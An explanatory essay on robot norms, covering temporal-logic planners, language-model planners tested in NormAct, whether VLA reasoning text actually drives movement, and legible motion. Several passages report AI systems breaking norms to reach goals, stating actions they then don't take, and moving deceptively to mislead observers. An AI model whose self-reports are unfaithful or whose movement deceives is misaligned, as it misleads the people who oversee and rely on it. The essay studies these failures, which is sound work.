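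Malle and colleagues point out that prohibitions are hard for a robot to learn by watching people, because there is usually nothing to see when people obey one. A robot could watch shoppers for a long time without noticing that they were refraining from theft. The researchers recommend that designers supply a starting set of norms, which the robot then updates through instruction, observation and people's disapproval, so designers still need a language for writing the starting set.

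### Always, eventually, next and until

The temporal logic that the Tufts planner uses is called linear temporal logic. It begins with plain facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the doorway", and joins them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). It then adds four operators:

| Operator | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later step |
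| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the next step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | φ stays true until ψ is true, and ψ does become true |

"Never block the doorway" becomes `G ¬blocking`, and "deliver the packet" becomes `F delivered`. The context goes before an arrow, so "don't talk in the library" becomes `G (library → ¬talking)`.

"Next" is useful for norms that depend on what has just happened. The hospital robot that had to go on to the ward if it entered the corridor from the kitchen would follow `G ((kitchen ∧ X corridor) → X X ward)`. This means that whenever the robot is in the kitchen at one step and the corridor at the next, it must be in the ward at the step after that. Software can work out from the formula what the robot has to remember, whereas with a reward someone would have to add that memory by hand.

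"Until" is more likely to mislead. A designer might write the rule about painkillers as `¬give U approved`, meaning that the robot must not give the dose until the physician approves it. In ordinary English, the robot follows that rule if the physician never approves and it never gives the dose. In temporal logic, the same outcome violates the rule, because "until" also requires that the approval eventually comes. A planner using this formula would treat getting the approval as part of its task, and might repeatedly ask the physician for it. The designer probably wanted `G ¬(give ∧ ¬approved)`, "never give the dose without approval", but someone skimming the two formulas could easily take them for the same norm.

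Arnold and colleagues argue that temporal logic lets people read, inspect and correct a robot's objectives directly, partly because its operators are close to English words. That is fair for engineers, provided they are careful with operators such as "until", but nurses and shoppers need a translation. The software described in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) turns each formula into an English clause with "must", and puts "make sure that" in front if the robot isn't the subject.

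The translator handles fewer norms than the planner does, so a robot could obey a norm that it can't put into words. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) reports that its language system handles only formulas with a single "always" or "eventually", applied to facts that each concern at most one object. The corridor norm is too complicated for it. So is "don't stand between a person and the door", since "between" relates several things at once. A builder who wants bystanders to be able to read every norm has to either extend the translator or keep to norms it can handle. Those include the safer version of the painkiller rule and most rules of the form "in this situation, never do that".

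### The shop robot

In Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz's example, a robot goes to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its owner wants both but has given it enough money for only one. The robot can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave. Its goal is to leave the shop with as many items as possible, and it has a norm against shoplifting. The goal isn't a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense, because no community demands it of shoppers, but the planner takes goals and norms in the same form.

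That form is the Violation Enumeration Language (VEL), which extends temporal logic so that it can refer to objects. The two rules are:

Errand: `for each x: F (leftStore ∧ holding(x))`

Theft norm: `for each x: G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))`

The errand means that, for each item, the robot should at some point be outside the shop holding it. The theft norm means that the robot should never be outside the shop holding an item it hasn't bought.

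The words "for each" have their own symbol in VEL. The planner treats a "for each" rule as a separate rule for each object and counts how many of these the robot breaks, so stealing two items counts as two violations instead of one. VEL also has the ordinary "for all" of standard logic. If the errand had used that, a robot that came home with only the glasses would have failed as completely as one that came home with nothing. Since the robot couldn't afford both items, it would have had no reason to buy either.

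The English translation loses this distinction. It states the errand as "I must leave the store while holding everything", which an owner could easily read as all or nothing.

The planner compares the possible plans by their violations:

| What the robot does | Theft norm (higher priority) | Errand (lower priority) |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the glasses and steals the watch | 1 | 0 |
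| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The planner uses lexicographic comparison, the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first is the same. It compares the plans on theft first. Stealing the watch loses because it involves one theft and the other plans involve none, even though it scores perfectly on the errand. The other two plans tie on theft, so the planner compares them on the errand, and buying the glasses wins because it leaves one item behind instead of two.

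The outcome depends on the ranking as much as on the rules. If both rules had the same priority and a weight of 1, buying the glasses and stealing the watch would each carry a penalty of 1. The planner could then pick either, so the robot might shoplift despite having a rule against it. Even with the right ranking, buying the glasses and buying the watch are tied. If the owner asks why the robot chose the glasses, the true answer is that nothing in its rules favoured them.

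### From the norms to a plan

The planner also needs a model of the world, in the form of a Markov decision process. This lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and how likely each action is to lead to each other state. In the shop, a state records where the items are, what the robot has paid for and whether it has left. The planner then works in four steps.

1. It turns each rule, for each object, into a finite state machine, a simple device that is always in one of a few states and changes state as the facts change. The machine for the theft norm and the watch has two states, "not stolen" and "stolen". It starts in "not stolen" and switches for good if the robot is ever out of the shop holding a watch it hasn't bought. Similarly, the errand's machine for the watch switches from "not obtained" to "obtained".

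2. It multiplies the machines with the model of the world. Each combined state describes both the shop and how the robot stands with every rule, for example "outside with both items, glasses paid for, watch stolen". A combined state therefore contains everything about the past that matters to the rules, and the planner can choose the next action from it without looking further back. For the corridor norm, the machine would have a state for "in the corridor from the kitchen", which is just the memory that the robot needs.

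3. It attaches scores to the moves between combined states. Obtaining an item earns a point on the errand and stealing one loses a point on the theft norm. The planner keeps the two totals separate, so that it can compare them by priority.

4. It runs value iteration, a standard method for finding the best action in every state. The planner gives each combined state a provisional value, then repeatedly improves it by looking one action ahead and adding what the action earns to the value of the state it leads to.

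The fourth step is easiest to see from a state near the exit. Suppose the robot is holding the glasses and the watch but has paid only for the glasses. If it leaves now, it gains two points on the errand and loses one on the theft norm. If it puts the watch back and then leaves, it gains only one point on the errand but loses none for theft. The theft norm takes priority, so the planner marks putting the watch back as the better action and updates the value of that state. The values of earlier states then change in turn, back towards the entrance. Once the values stop changing, the plan is to pick up the glasses, buy them and leave, or just to leave if the robot has no money.

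Step 1 works only for rules that a finite stretch of behaviour can prove broken, such as the rule against theft, or prove fulfilled, such as the errand. Logicians call the first kind of formula "safe" and the second "co-safe". A rule that the robot must keep returning to its charger for ever is neither, because no finite record could prove that it had been kept or broken. Excluding such rules matters little for a robot that runs errands.

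The two rules also don't determine a single plan. The robot could pick up the watch and put it back ten times before buying the glasses without violating either rule any further. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty for every action, at the lowest priority, so that the robot takes the shortest of the equally good plans. This is sensible, but the penalty amounts to a third rule, "don't waste time", and anyone who publishes the robot's rules should include it.

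### Why the ranking has to be readable too

Each rule in this system has a priority and a weight. A violation at a higher priority outweighs any number of violations at a lower one. Arnold and colleagues give the example that nobody would kill a party guest to avoid having to remember the guest's name, however often they might forget it. Among rules of equal priority, the weights determine how many violations of one rule outweigh a violation of another. If one rule has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, the robot will break the second rule twice, but not four times, to avoid breaking the first once.

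A large enough weight could have the same effect as a priority, but Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to keep the two separate, partly because the designer may not know how many objects the robot will encounter. Suppose theft weighs 10 and each missing item weighs 1. These weights rule out stealing in the shop with two items. In a bigger shop, stealing a trolley might let the robot bring home eleven more items that it had paid for, and it would then steal the trolley because leaving those items behind would weigh 11.

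People who can read a robot's rules but not their ranking can't tell how it will resolve a conflict between them. Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies under two rules, "don't block doorways" and "don't be late". In one hospital, the rules have equal priority, blocking a doorway weighs 5, and each minute of delay weighs 1. When the only place to stop is in a doorway, the robot waits elsewhere if the delay would be less than five minutes and blocks the doorway if it would be longer. With an eight-minute wait known in advance, the robot blocks the doorway immediately, because waiting five minutes first would add five points for delay to the five for blocking the doorway. In another hospital, the doorway rule has higher priority, so the robot waits without limit, whatever it is carrying.

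Staff who saw only the two rules would see the same list in both hospitals, but they might well object to either ranking. Five minutes is a poor reason to block a fire exit, and waiting indefinitely is dangerous if the robot is carrying blood for an operation. Objecting would be easier if the hospital stated the ranking in ordinary units, such as "will block a doorway to avoid a delay of more than five minutes" or "will never block a doorway, however late it is". The weights alone are not enough, because their effect depends on the units the planner uses. If a programmer switched the clock from minutes to seconds without changing the weights, the robot with the five-minute limit would block a doorway to save six seconds.

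An earlier version of the planner shows how a hidden setting can change what weights mean. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms with weights but no priorities. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people while they were speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for not letting people get injured. The planner could suspend a norm at any time step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

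The robot mostly behaved as one would want. When it found a puddle that would damage it but would dry up in three steps, it waited, at a cost of about 3 instead of 200. When it found broken glass, a person had a one in eight chance at each step of walking into the room and getting hurt. Leaving the glass for a single step would have had a cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up even though this damaged the robot.

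In the last scenario, the person was on the phone and the robot could warn them. It interrupted the call and then left the glass on the floor for good. The penalty for interrupting was about 4, after allowing for the chance that the call would end first. Leaving the floor dirty forever added 100, and the total of about 104 was still less than the 200 penalty for damage.

The figure of 100 comes from a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count for 1 per cent less than the one before it. The penalty for a dirty floor is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which adds up to 100. With the same norms and weights but a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty would add up to 250, and the robot would have damaged itself to clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. A person who inspected this robot's norms and weights would also need to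 know the discount factor to predict what the robot would do.

The later planner removes that setting by counting each violation once, without discounting. Duration therefore no longer matters, so blocking a doorway for a second counts the same as blocking it for an hour. To penalize the hospital robot for each minute of delay in VEL, a designer would have to treat each minute as a separate object.

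Priorities are much easier to read than weights, but they are rigid, especially when the results of actions are uncertain. In that case, the planner applies the priorities to the average number of violations it expects. The hospital robot with the strict doorway rule would then accept an hour's delay to reduce its chance of blocking a doorway by one in a million. Few people would want that for doorways, though some might for serious injuries. It seems best to keep strict priority for a few norms that people would refuse to trade, and to publish the exchange rates for the rest.

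### What the planner has to know, and what it can't

Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes every action has a certain result, the robot knows what that result will be, and it can observe everything relevant about its surroundings. The planning can handle random outcomes, but the method for explaining the plan can't, because it compares what the robot did with a single alternative. The planning also depends on the other two assumptions, and neither would hold for a robot in a real shop. In the simulation, `bought(watch)` is either true or false, but a real robot would have to infer it from a receipt or a signal from the till. If the payment failed and the robot didn't notice, it would leave with a watch it hadn't paid for, and its planner would record no violation.

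The faulty map that Starship blamed in Pittsburgh would be an error of the same kind. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) propose a way of writing norms that would make such errors easier to locate. Each norm is a statement about roles, actions and objects, such as "a buyer must pay a seller" or "the customer pays before the waiter serves food". A separate list, called the grounding, connects the roles and objects to particular people, robots and things. The same football norms can then apply to children who use two trees as goalposts and to robots at a tournament. If a delivery robot kept its norm about ramps apart from its list of what counts as a ramp, an investigator could tell whether the norm or the list was wrong. The list could still be wrong, so somebody would have to check it against the street.

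The next limit is computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of rules. In the shop, two rules and two objects require four machines with two states each, so each state of the shop can have up to 16 combinations of machine states. Ten items would require 20 machines and give about a million combinations, and twenty items would give about a trillion. Many of these combinations could never occur, but the number still grows far too fast for a supermarket. In their poster on the planner, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call it "impractical for nontrivial domains".

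The obvious remedy is to load only the norms that matter in the present context, and Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest looking for ways to do this. If 95 per cent of norms do belong to a single context, this could greatly reduce the number the planner has to handle. But the robot then has to recognise its context. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that artificial agents could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. Trained models may well have overtaken that judgement in the seven years since. Even so, whatever recognises the context determines which norms the planner uses. A hospital could publish a complete and sensible list of norms, and a patient would still not know whether the robot had loaded the relevant one.

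The hardest limit concerns norms that nobody thought to write down. A missing norm has no weight in this system, so the planner chooses arbitrarily between plans that satisfy its written rules equally well. The shop robot's two rules don't prohibit it from handling every item on the shelf or standing in front of the till. Some norms can't be written until someone extends the model of the world. The model of the shop contains items and a robot but no other customers, so no formula can require the robot to queue. Adding customers would make it possible to write that norm, but would also increase the number of states the planner has to search.

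Designers can reduce this problem by reusing norms that others have written and tested. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues want norms stated explicitly and separately from the rest of the agent, so that it can adapt to settings its designers didn't foresee. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) also argues that norms written in logic carry over to new worlds better than rewards do, as long as the new world shares the same basic facts. An open-air market stall doesn't meet that condition for the shop robot. There is no shop to leave, so `leftStore` never becomes true, and the robot could steal everything on the stall without violating its norm against theft.

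## When the planner is a trained model

The shop robot's planner works from two rules that anyone can check by hand, but it can handle only a very small shop. Many robots and driving systems of 2025 and 2026 use a trained model instead, which has learned from large collections of text, images or demonstrations. Such a model can cope with a kitchen or a street that nobody has described to it in logic. The drawback is that it may contain no norm that a person can point to. How much this matters depends on how the builder arranges the system, and three arrangements are common:

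| Arrangement | Where the norms sit | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A language model proposes steps, and other software carries them out | In the prompt, if someone has written them there, and otherwise in the model's training | The prompt, the available actions and the proposed steps |
| One model writes out its reasoning and then produces movements | In the examples the model learned from | The text and the movements, but not the link between them |
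| A learning robot chooses only among actions that explicit norms allow | In a separate list of required, permitted and forbidden actions | The list, but not why the robot prefers one permitted action to another |

### A language model that proposes steps

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners that use a language model follow norms they haven't been told about. In the simulator, the model receives a picture of the scene from the robot's viewpoint, a goal, and a list of 18 actions, such as opening a door, knocking, speaking to someone or picking something up. It replies with a sequence of actions and a short reason for each. A person could read all of this before the robot moved, but nobody can read how the model gets from the picture to the plan, which is where it takes a norm into account or overlooks it.

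There are 550 scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the robot can reach an ordinary goal by either keeping or breaking a norm. In one task, the robot is visiting a friend who asks it to find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The robot can go in and take the ball, or stay outside and tell the friend where it is. Zhao and colleagues scored the actions separately for reaching the goal and for keeping the norm, and ignored the notes.

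They ran three planners, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on every scene under three conditions. The instruction contained only the goal, or the goal with a broad reminder such as "please follow traffic rules", or the goal with the exact rule. The results for all eleven tasks and for six of them were, in per cent:

| Task | Norm kept, goal only | Norm kept, broad reminder | Norm kept, exact rule | Norm and goal, exact rule |
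|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
| Giving way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Avoiding private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 47.3 |
| Returning shared objects | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| Road crossing | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 29.3 |
| Queue waiting | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |

Without a reminder, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7 per cent. In 779 of the 1,650 trials they reached the goal by breaking the norm, the most common outcome. The planners could often behave better when told to, most clearly in the trials with private rooms, where their score rose from 0.7 to 71.3 per cent. That rise slightly overstates the improvement, because in 24 per cent of the trials with the exact rule, the robot stayed out of the bedroom but never let its friend know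 where the ball was.

Some of the lowest scores may be partly due to the scoring method. An episode ends when the model judges it has finished the task, so a planner that was asked to eat some bread, ate it and stopped would score zero for not washing the bowl. The exact rule about bedrooms forbids entering "without permission", but the scoring fails any robot that goes in, even if it asked first. The scenes are also synthetic and short, and Zhao and colleagues say the norms are not culturally universal.

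The queue results are harder to dismiss. Even when prompted not to cut in line, the planners waited their turn in only about a third of trials. The prompts didn't rank the norm against the goal, and a norm in a prompt is one more piece of text for the model to take into account. In the shop robot's planner, by contrast, nothing can outweigh a top-priority norm. As the reminders became more explicit, failures to notice the norm fell from 47.3 to 12.5 per cent of trials, but failures to reconcile it with the goal rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. A language model assigned these labels, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 97 of 120.

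Zhao and colleagues also tried giving Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. Five general norms retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000, raised compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. A short description of the relevant facts in the scene raised it to 67.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that noticing which facts matter is harder for the planner than knowing the norms. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, and some of the descriptions went beyond neutral facts, such as the one for private rooms, which included the instruction to "consider whether you should enter".

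They then trained a small model, NormPredictor, to write down which norm applies in the picture. It named the right norm in 67.3 per cent of scenes, and its hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2 per cent. This design is attractive for transparency because the norm appears in writing before the planner acts, so a person could correct it. But correct text isn't enough, since NormPredictor named the right norm in 94 per cent of the private-room scenes, and with its hints Gemini both kept that norm and reached the goal in only 16 per cent.

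### Which mug?

A robot may also need norms to understand a request. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and there are one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. If they are about to have a drink, they mean the clean one, but if they are washing up, they probably mean a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work this out.

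They wrote 120 such scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object indicated by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most, and used templates to turn these into 9,000 written scenes. The twelve models they tested chose the right object about 44 per cent of the time on average. Adding a description of the scene in formal logic made almost no difference to the average, but listing the norms raised it to 70.5 per cent. GPT-4.1, the best of the models, went from 57.0 per cent with only the written description to 99.6 per cent with the logic and the list.

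Most of these models were small, and all were older than the ones in NormAct, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The expected answers are also less certain than a score out of 100 suggests. Depending on the norm, only 31 to 65 per cent of people's responses picked just the expected object. Many included a second object, so a robot that asked "which one?" would often be behaving sensibly.

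The more durable result is that a short list of norms helped a lot, while retrieving norms from NormBank had helped Gemini only a little. The list contained the same norms that Abrams and colleagues had used to build the scenes. A builder could write a list of that length for a robot in one kitchen, post it on the wall and put the same words in the prompt, but for a robot that goes anywhere, somebody or something first has to choose which norms to list.

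### Reasoning text before the movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a plain version that learns this from recorded demonstrations and produces no plan a person could read. If it follows a norm, that is probably because the demonstrators did. A reasoning VLA also learns to write a plan in words, and then produces movements that are supposed to follow from it.

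DeepThinkVLA, a research model for robot arms, writes a few sentences about the scene and its next move, such as turning the knob on a stove. It then commands ten small movements of the hand and gripper, and starts again. Alpamayo 1.5, an open-source driving model, writes shorter text that often sounds like a justification. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model decided to accelerate through a junction "since the straight traffic light is green", although the car was turning left and the arrow for its lane was yellow.

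A person who reads that sentence can spot the mistake, which is an advantage over both a plain VLA and models that reason in predicted images or internal numbers. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that people can read and rewrite only text. But the sentence explains the acceleration only if the model accelerated because of it.

Reasoning text can improve a robot's performance without explaining its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) finds that reasoning helps when it shapes what the model learns, and that longer or more explicit text doesn't help by itself. A robot might therefore move better because it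 was trained to write about grasping, even if the text it writes while acting has no effect on its movements.

### Does the text drive the action?

An experimenter can test whether the text drives the robot's actions by changing only the text and comparing the robot's movements. The experimenter can reverse a claim, replace the text with a correct version, fill it with gibberish or delete it. If the text drives the action, the movements should change to fit the new text. If they stay the same, the text has no effect on them. If they change in ways unrelated to the new meaning, the text affects the robot's actions but doesn't explain them.

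Karnik and colleagues found fairly good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its text. When they replaced the sentence about the green light with one about stopping for the yellow arrow, the car slowed, and the average distance between its planned path and the recorded one fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. They also built a monitor that predicts, while the model is still writing, whether its reasoning will be correct, and steers the model towards better wording if not. The share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. On the 300 simulated drives that had gone worst without the monitor, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Over all 888 drives, the fall was too small to be statistically significant.

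Other results for the same model are less encouraging. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the model's reasoning in one scene with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the planned path didn't change. One scene can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the text sometimes has no effect. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo's text responded suitably to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases and its path in 15.4 per cent, but both did so for the same reason in only 4.6 per cent. In one scene, the text stated that the car would yield to a cyclist, but the model then steered without slowing down.

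The results for DeepThinkVLA are the most puzzling, because two careful experiments seem to disagree. Trinh and colleagues gave the model garbled instructions, such as to turn on the cream cheese box when the task was to turn on the stove. In some runs the model reasoned from the garbled instruction, and in others they inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct one. Inserting the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, so the text clearly influenced what the robot did. The success rate was still 38 points below normal, though, and they had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points.

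Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction the same and changed only the robot's reasoning text. The robot succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes with its own reasoning, 89 per cent with correct reasoning, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasoning. With 100 episodes in each condition, they can't rule out real differences of up to about ten points. But the gripper's commands changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited cases, and the changes had no clear relation to what the new text meant.

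The two results are compatible if the text matters mainly when nothing else identifies the goal. Trinh and colleagues corrupted the instruction and chose ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot couldn't tell from the image which one to do. In most of Karnik and colleagues' episodes, the robot could probably have worked out what to do without its own text. An earlier study they cite found that DeepThinkVLA responds to the names of objects in its reasoning but hardly at all to spatial terms or the order of steps. Editing the text might therefore let a person correct which object the robot picks up, but not how it moves.

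Relying on this model's statements about its gripper would be especially unwise. When its text announced a grasp or a release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not be errors, since the hand may need more than ten small movements to reach an object. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After the robot announced a release, its gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

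Builders have tried to close this gap by rewarding consistency. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check whether a driving model's description of the scene, justification, chosen manoeuvre and path agree, and used the critic's scores in training. On drives recorded in Germany, 61.4 per cent of outputs were fully consistent, against 43.4 per cent with training on the path alone, though path error was about 4 per cent higher. In the scenes with added hazards, the text and path both responded to the hazard 7.6 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. With 66 scenes, that seems to be five scenes against three, a difference Foutter and colleagues describe as 1.6 times better.

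They state that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could choose its path some other way and still write text that fits. Their stricter definition requires that changing "keep in lane" to "turn right" makes the car turn right, whatever the camera image shows. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a check that changes the image instead, removing an object to see whether the reasoning and the path change together.

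The edited claims in these experiments were about objects, grips and traffic. If a robot writes "I am keeping clear of the kerb ramp", its builder would have to run the same test on that sentence, in the places where the robot works, before presenting it as an explanation.

### A learner confined by explicit norms

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little argue that a robot can't genuinely explain how it dealt with a conflict of norms unless it represents the norms explicitly. With explicit norms, it can name the two that clashed and the one it gave up. If it has only learned from rewards, the only explanation it can give is that one action scored higher than another.

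Their argument is about learning from rewards, and it needs some adjustment for language models. A language model can easily write about a conflict between privacy and helping a friend. NormAct also shows that a rule in the prompt affects the plan, since adding the rule about bedrooms, with nothing else changed, raised the figure from 0.7 to 71.3 per cent. A robot that cited that rule for staying outside might therefore be giving part of the true cause. It still couldn't report how it weighed the rule against finding the ball, because it has no ranking of the two.

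Scheutz and Little's own method sets explicit limits on a learner. The robot first watches others who follow the norms. If it has only ever seen one action in a given situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats each as permitted, and it treats everything it hasn't seen as forbidden. These rules about what one must, may or must not do are called deontic constraints. The robot then learns by trial and error, but only among the permitted actions.

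They tried this in a simulated supermarket on a grid of 437 squares, where the task was to reach the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the robot had a single obligatory action on 278 of the 349 squares where it had a decision to make. It succeeded nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. Early in training on a full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could break norms more than 50 times in one attempt. The constrained robot broke none, but the setup guaranteed this, because every action in the simulation had its expected result and every permitted action came from a well-behaved shopper.

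An obligation to go north from a particular square is barely a norm, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that some of these obligations may just be efficient moves. They therefore added a second method that looks for what different trips have in common. It inferred from one trip to buy chicken and another to buy lettuce that a shopper must take a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These rules are much closer to reasons a person would accept, such as "I had to pay before leaving the store".

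But the method can't distinguish a norm from a habit. Both shoppers took a basket, so the method treated taking one as an obligation, although customers in real shops can carry a lettuce to the till without one. If a robot said it had fetched a basket out of duty, it would accurately report what had guided it but misstate the community's norms. The experiments also included no conflicts between norms and no human judgments of explanations, so the claim about genuine explanations is supported only by argument.

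### How much can written norms cover?

Any written list of norms, like the shop robot's rules, will leave out some that nobody thought of. Even a request for a mug depends on norms that few people would list. Learning norms by observation was supposed to help, but the demonstrators in the supermarket experiment were themselves trained programs. They had learned to behave because twelve hand-written monitors penalised them for shoplifting, blocking the exit, standing too close to others and so on. The experiment therefore shows more about how to pass on written norms than about how to do without them.

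Scheutz and Little accept that the action-level rules are tied to one shop's layout and may not transfer to another. They also accept that if an action has an unexpected result and the robot ends up somewhere it has never seen a shopper, it treats the place as forbidden and has no rule for getting out. They concede part of the objection by suggesting that the robot might then consult a trained model with broader knowledge.

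Trained models have that breadth, but the planners in NormAct seldom used it without prompting. A builder could let a trained model propose the plan and the relevant norm, while separate software checks each action against a list that people have approved. Scheutz and Little mention earlier work that adds such a "normative supervisor" to a learning agent.

NormAct suggests this is feasible for many everyday norms, because Zhao and colleagues had to write checks for all eleven to score the planners. For seven of the tasks, the checks are ordinary code that tests the robot's actions and position, such as whether it entered the road outside the crossing. The same code could run before each action and block violations, whatever reasoning the planner had written. In the simulator, however, the code has the crossing's exact location. A robot on Forbes Avenue would have to get that from its cameras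 or its map. A check that blocks the bedroom door also won't make the robot tell its friend where the ball is.

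## Showing the plan before and during the action

People who meet a robot on the pavement can infer its plan only from its movements and any lights, sounds or screens its makers have added, because they can't see its list of norms or the text its model writes before it moves. Ackerman had only a stationary machine to go by, but a robot can convey much more than that without being asked.

### Reading a goal from a movement

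Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. On the shortest path, the hand heads roughly towards both cups for most of the way, so someone watching can't tell until late which one it will pick up. If the hand swings out to one side first, the choice is clear much sooner, but the movement takes longer and looks odd to anyone who already knew which cup the robot would pick up.

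In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) express this difference mathematically. They assume that an observer expects the robot to move efficiently, for example by keeping distance or effort low. Legibility then concerns inferring the goal from a movement, while predictability concerns inferring the movement from a known goal.

Let S be the robot's starting point, Q its present position, C the cost of a path, and V(Q, G) the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to a goal G. The probability that the observer gives to G is:

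`P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))`

P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of Q with the cost of going there directly, so an inefficient path to G makes G less likely. The symbol ∝ means that we calculate the right-hand side for every goal and then scale the results to add up to 1.

Legibility is the average of this probability, for the robot's real goal, over a movement that lasts from time 0 to time T:

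`legibility = ∫ P(real goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t`

The weight f(t) shrinks as the movement goes on, because an early clue is worth more than a late one. Predictability depends only on the cost of the whole path, so the cheapest path is the most predictable:

`predictability = exp(−C(whole path))`

For a worked example, take two equally likely goals, A and B, each at an optimal cost of 8 from the start. The robot is going to A, and the observer sees the first part of one of these two paths:

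| Path | Cost so far | Left to A | Left to B | Probability of A | Total cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.73 | 9 |
| Exaggerated | 3.5 | 6 | 9 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The cost so far and the cost of 8 from the start are the same for both goals, so they cancel and only the remaining costs matter. The probability of A is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−7)) = 0.73 on the plain path and exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−9)) = 0.95 on the exaggerated path.

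The exaggerated path has an extra cost of 0.5 and brings the robot no nearer to A, but it takes the robot two units further from B. That is very informative for someone wondering whether the goal is A or B. Someone who already knows that the goal is A learns nothing from it and just sees a less efficient movement, whose predictability is multiplied by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The exaggeration makes the movement more legible but less predictable because legibility depends on how the costs of different goals compare, while predictability depends on the cost of reaching one. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that the two properties can conflict. A builder therefore has to know whether the people nearby have already been told the goal, because if they have, exaggeration just wastes time.

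A robot that followed only the formula could keep exaggerating its movement to gain the last few hundredths of probability. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how surprising the movement may become. In their studies, legibility rose within the limit, but beyond it people became confused and less confident that they knew what the robot intended. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that the observer considers only the listed goals. A person who sees an arm swing far out to the side may start to think that the robot has a third goal or a fault.

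A clear movement can also be deceptive. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception. In the example, a robot going to A could first take a path that leaves 9 units to A and 6 to B, and the observer would be 95 per cent sure that it was going to B.

### From a movement to a whole task

Robots also carry out tasks made up of many actions, such as loading a trolley and taking it to a ward, and an observer may be unsure what the sequence is for. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) offer a four-step method for making such plans legible without building a special planner. It works with planners that read PDDL, a standard language in which a designer lists the facts that can be true and, for each action, the facts it requires and changes.

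1. A planner produces many different plans for the robot's real goal, up to 200 in their tests.
2. The software translates each plan into the observer's picture of the robot's task, as far as the robot can estimate it.
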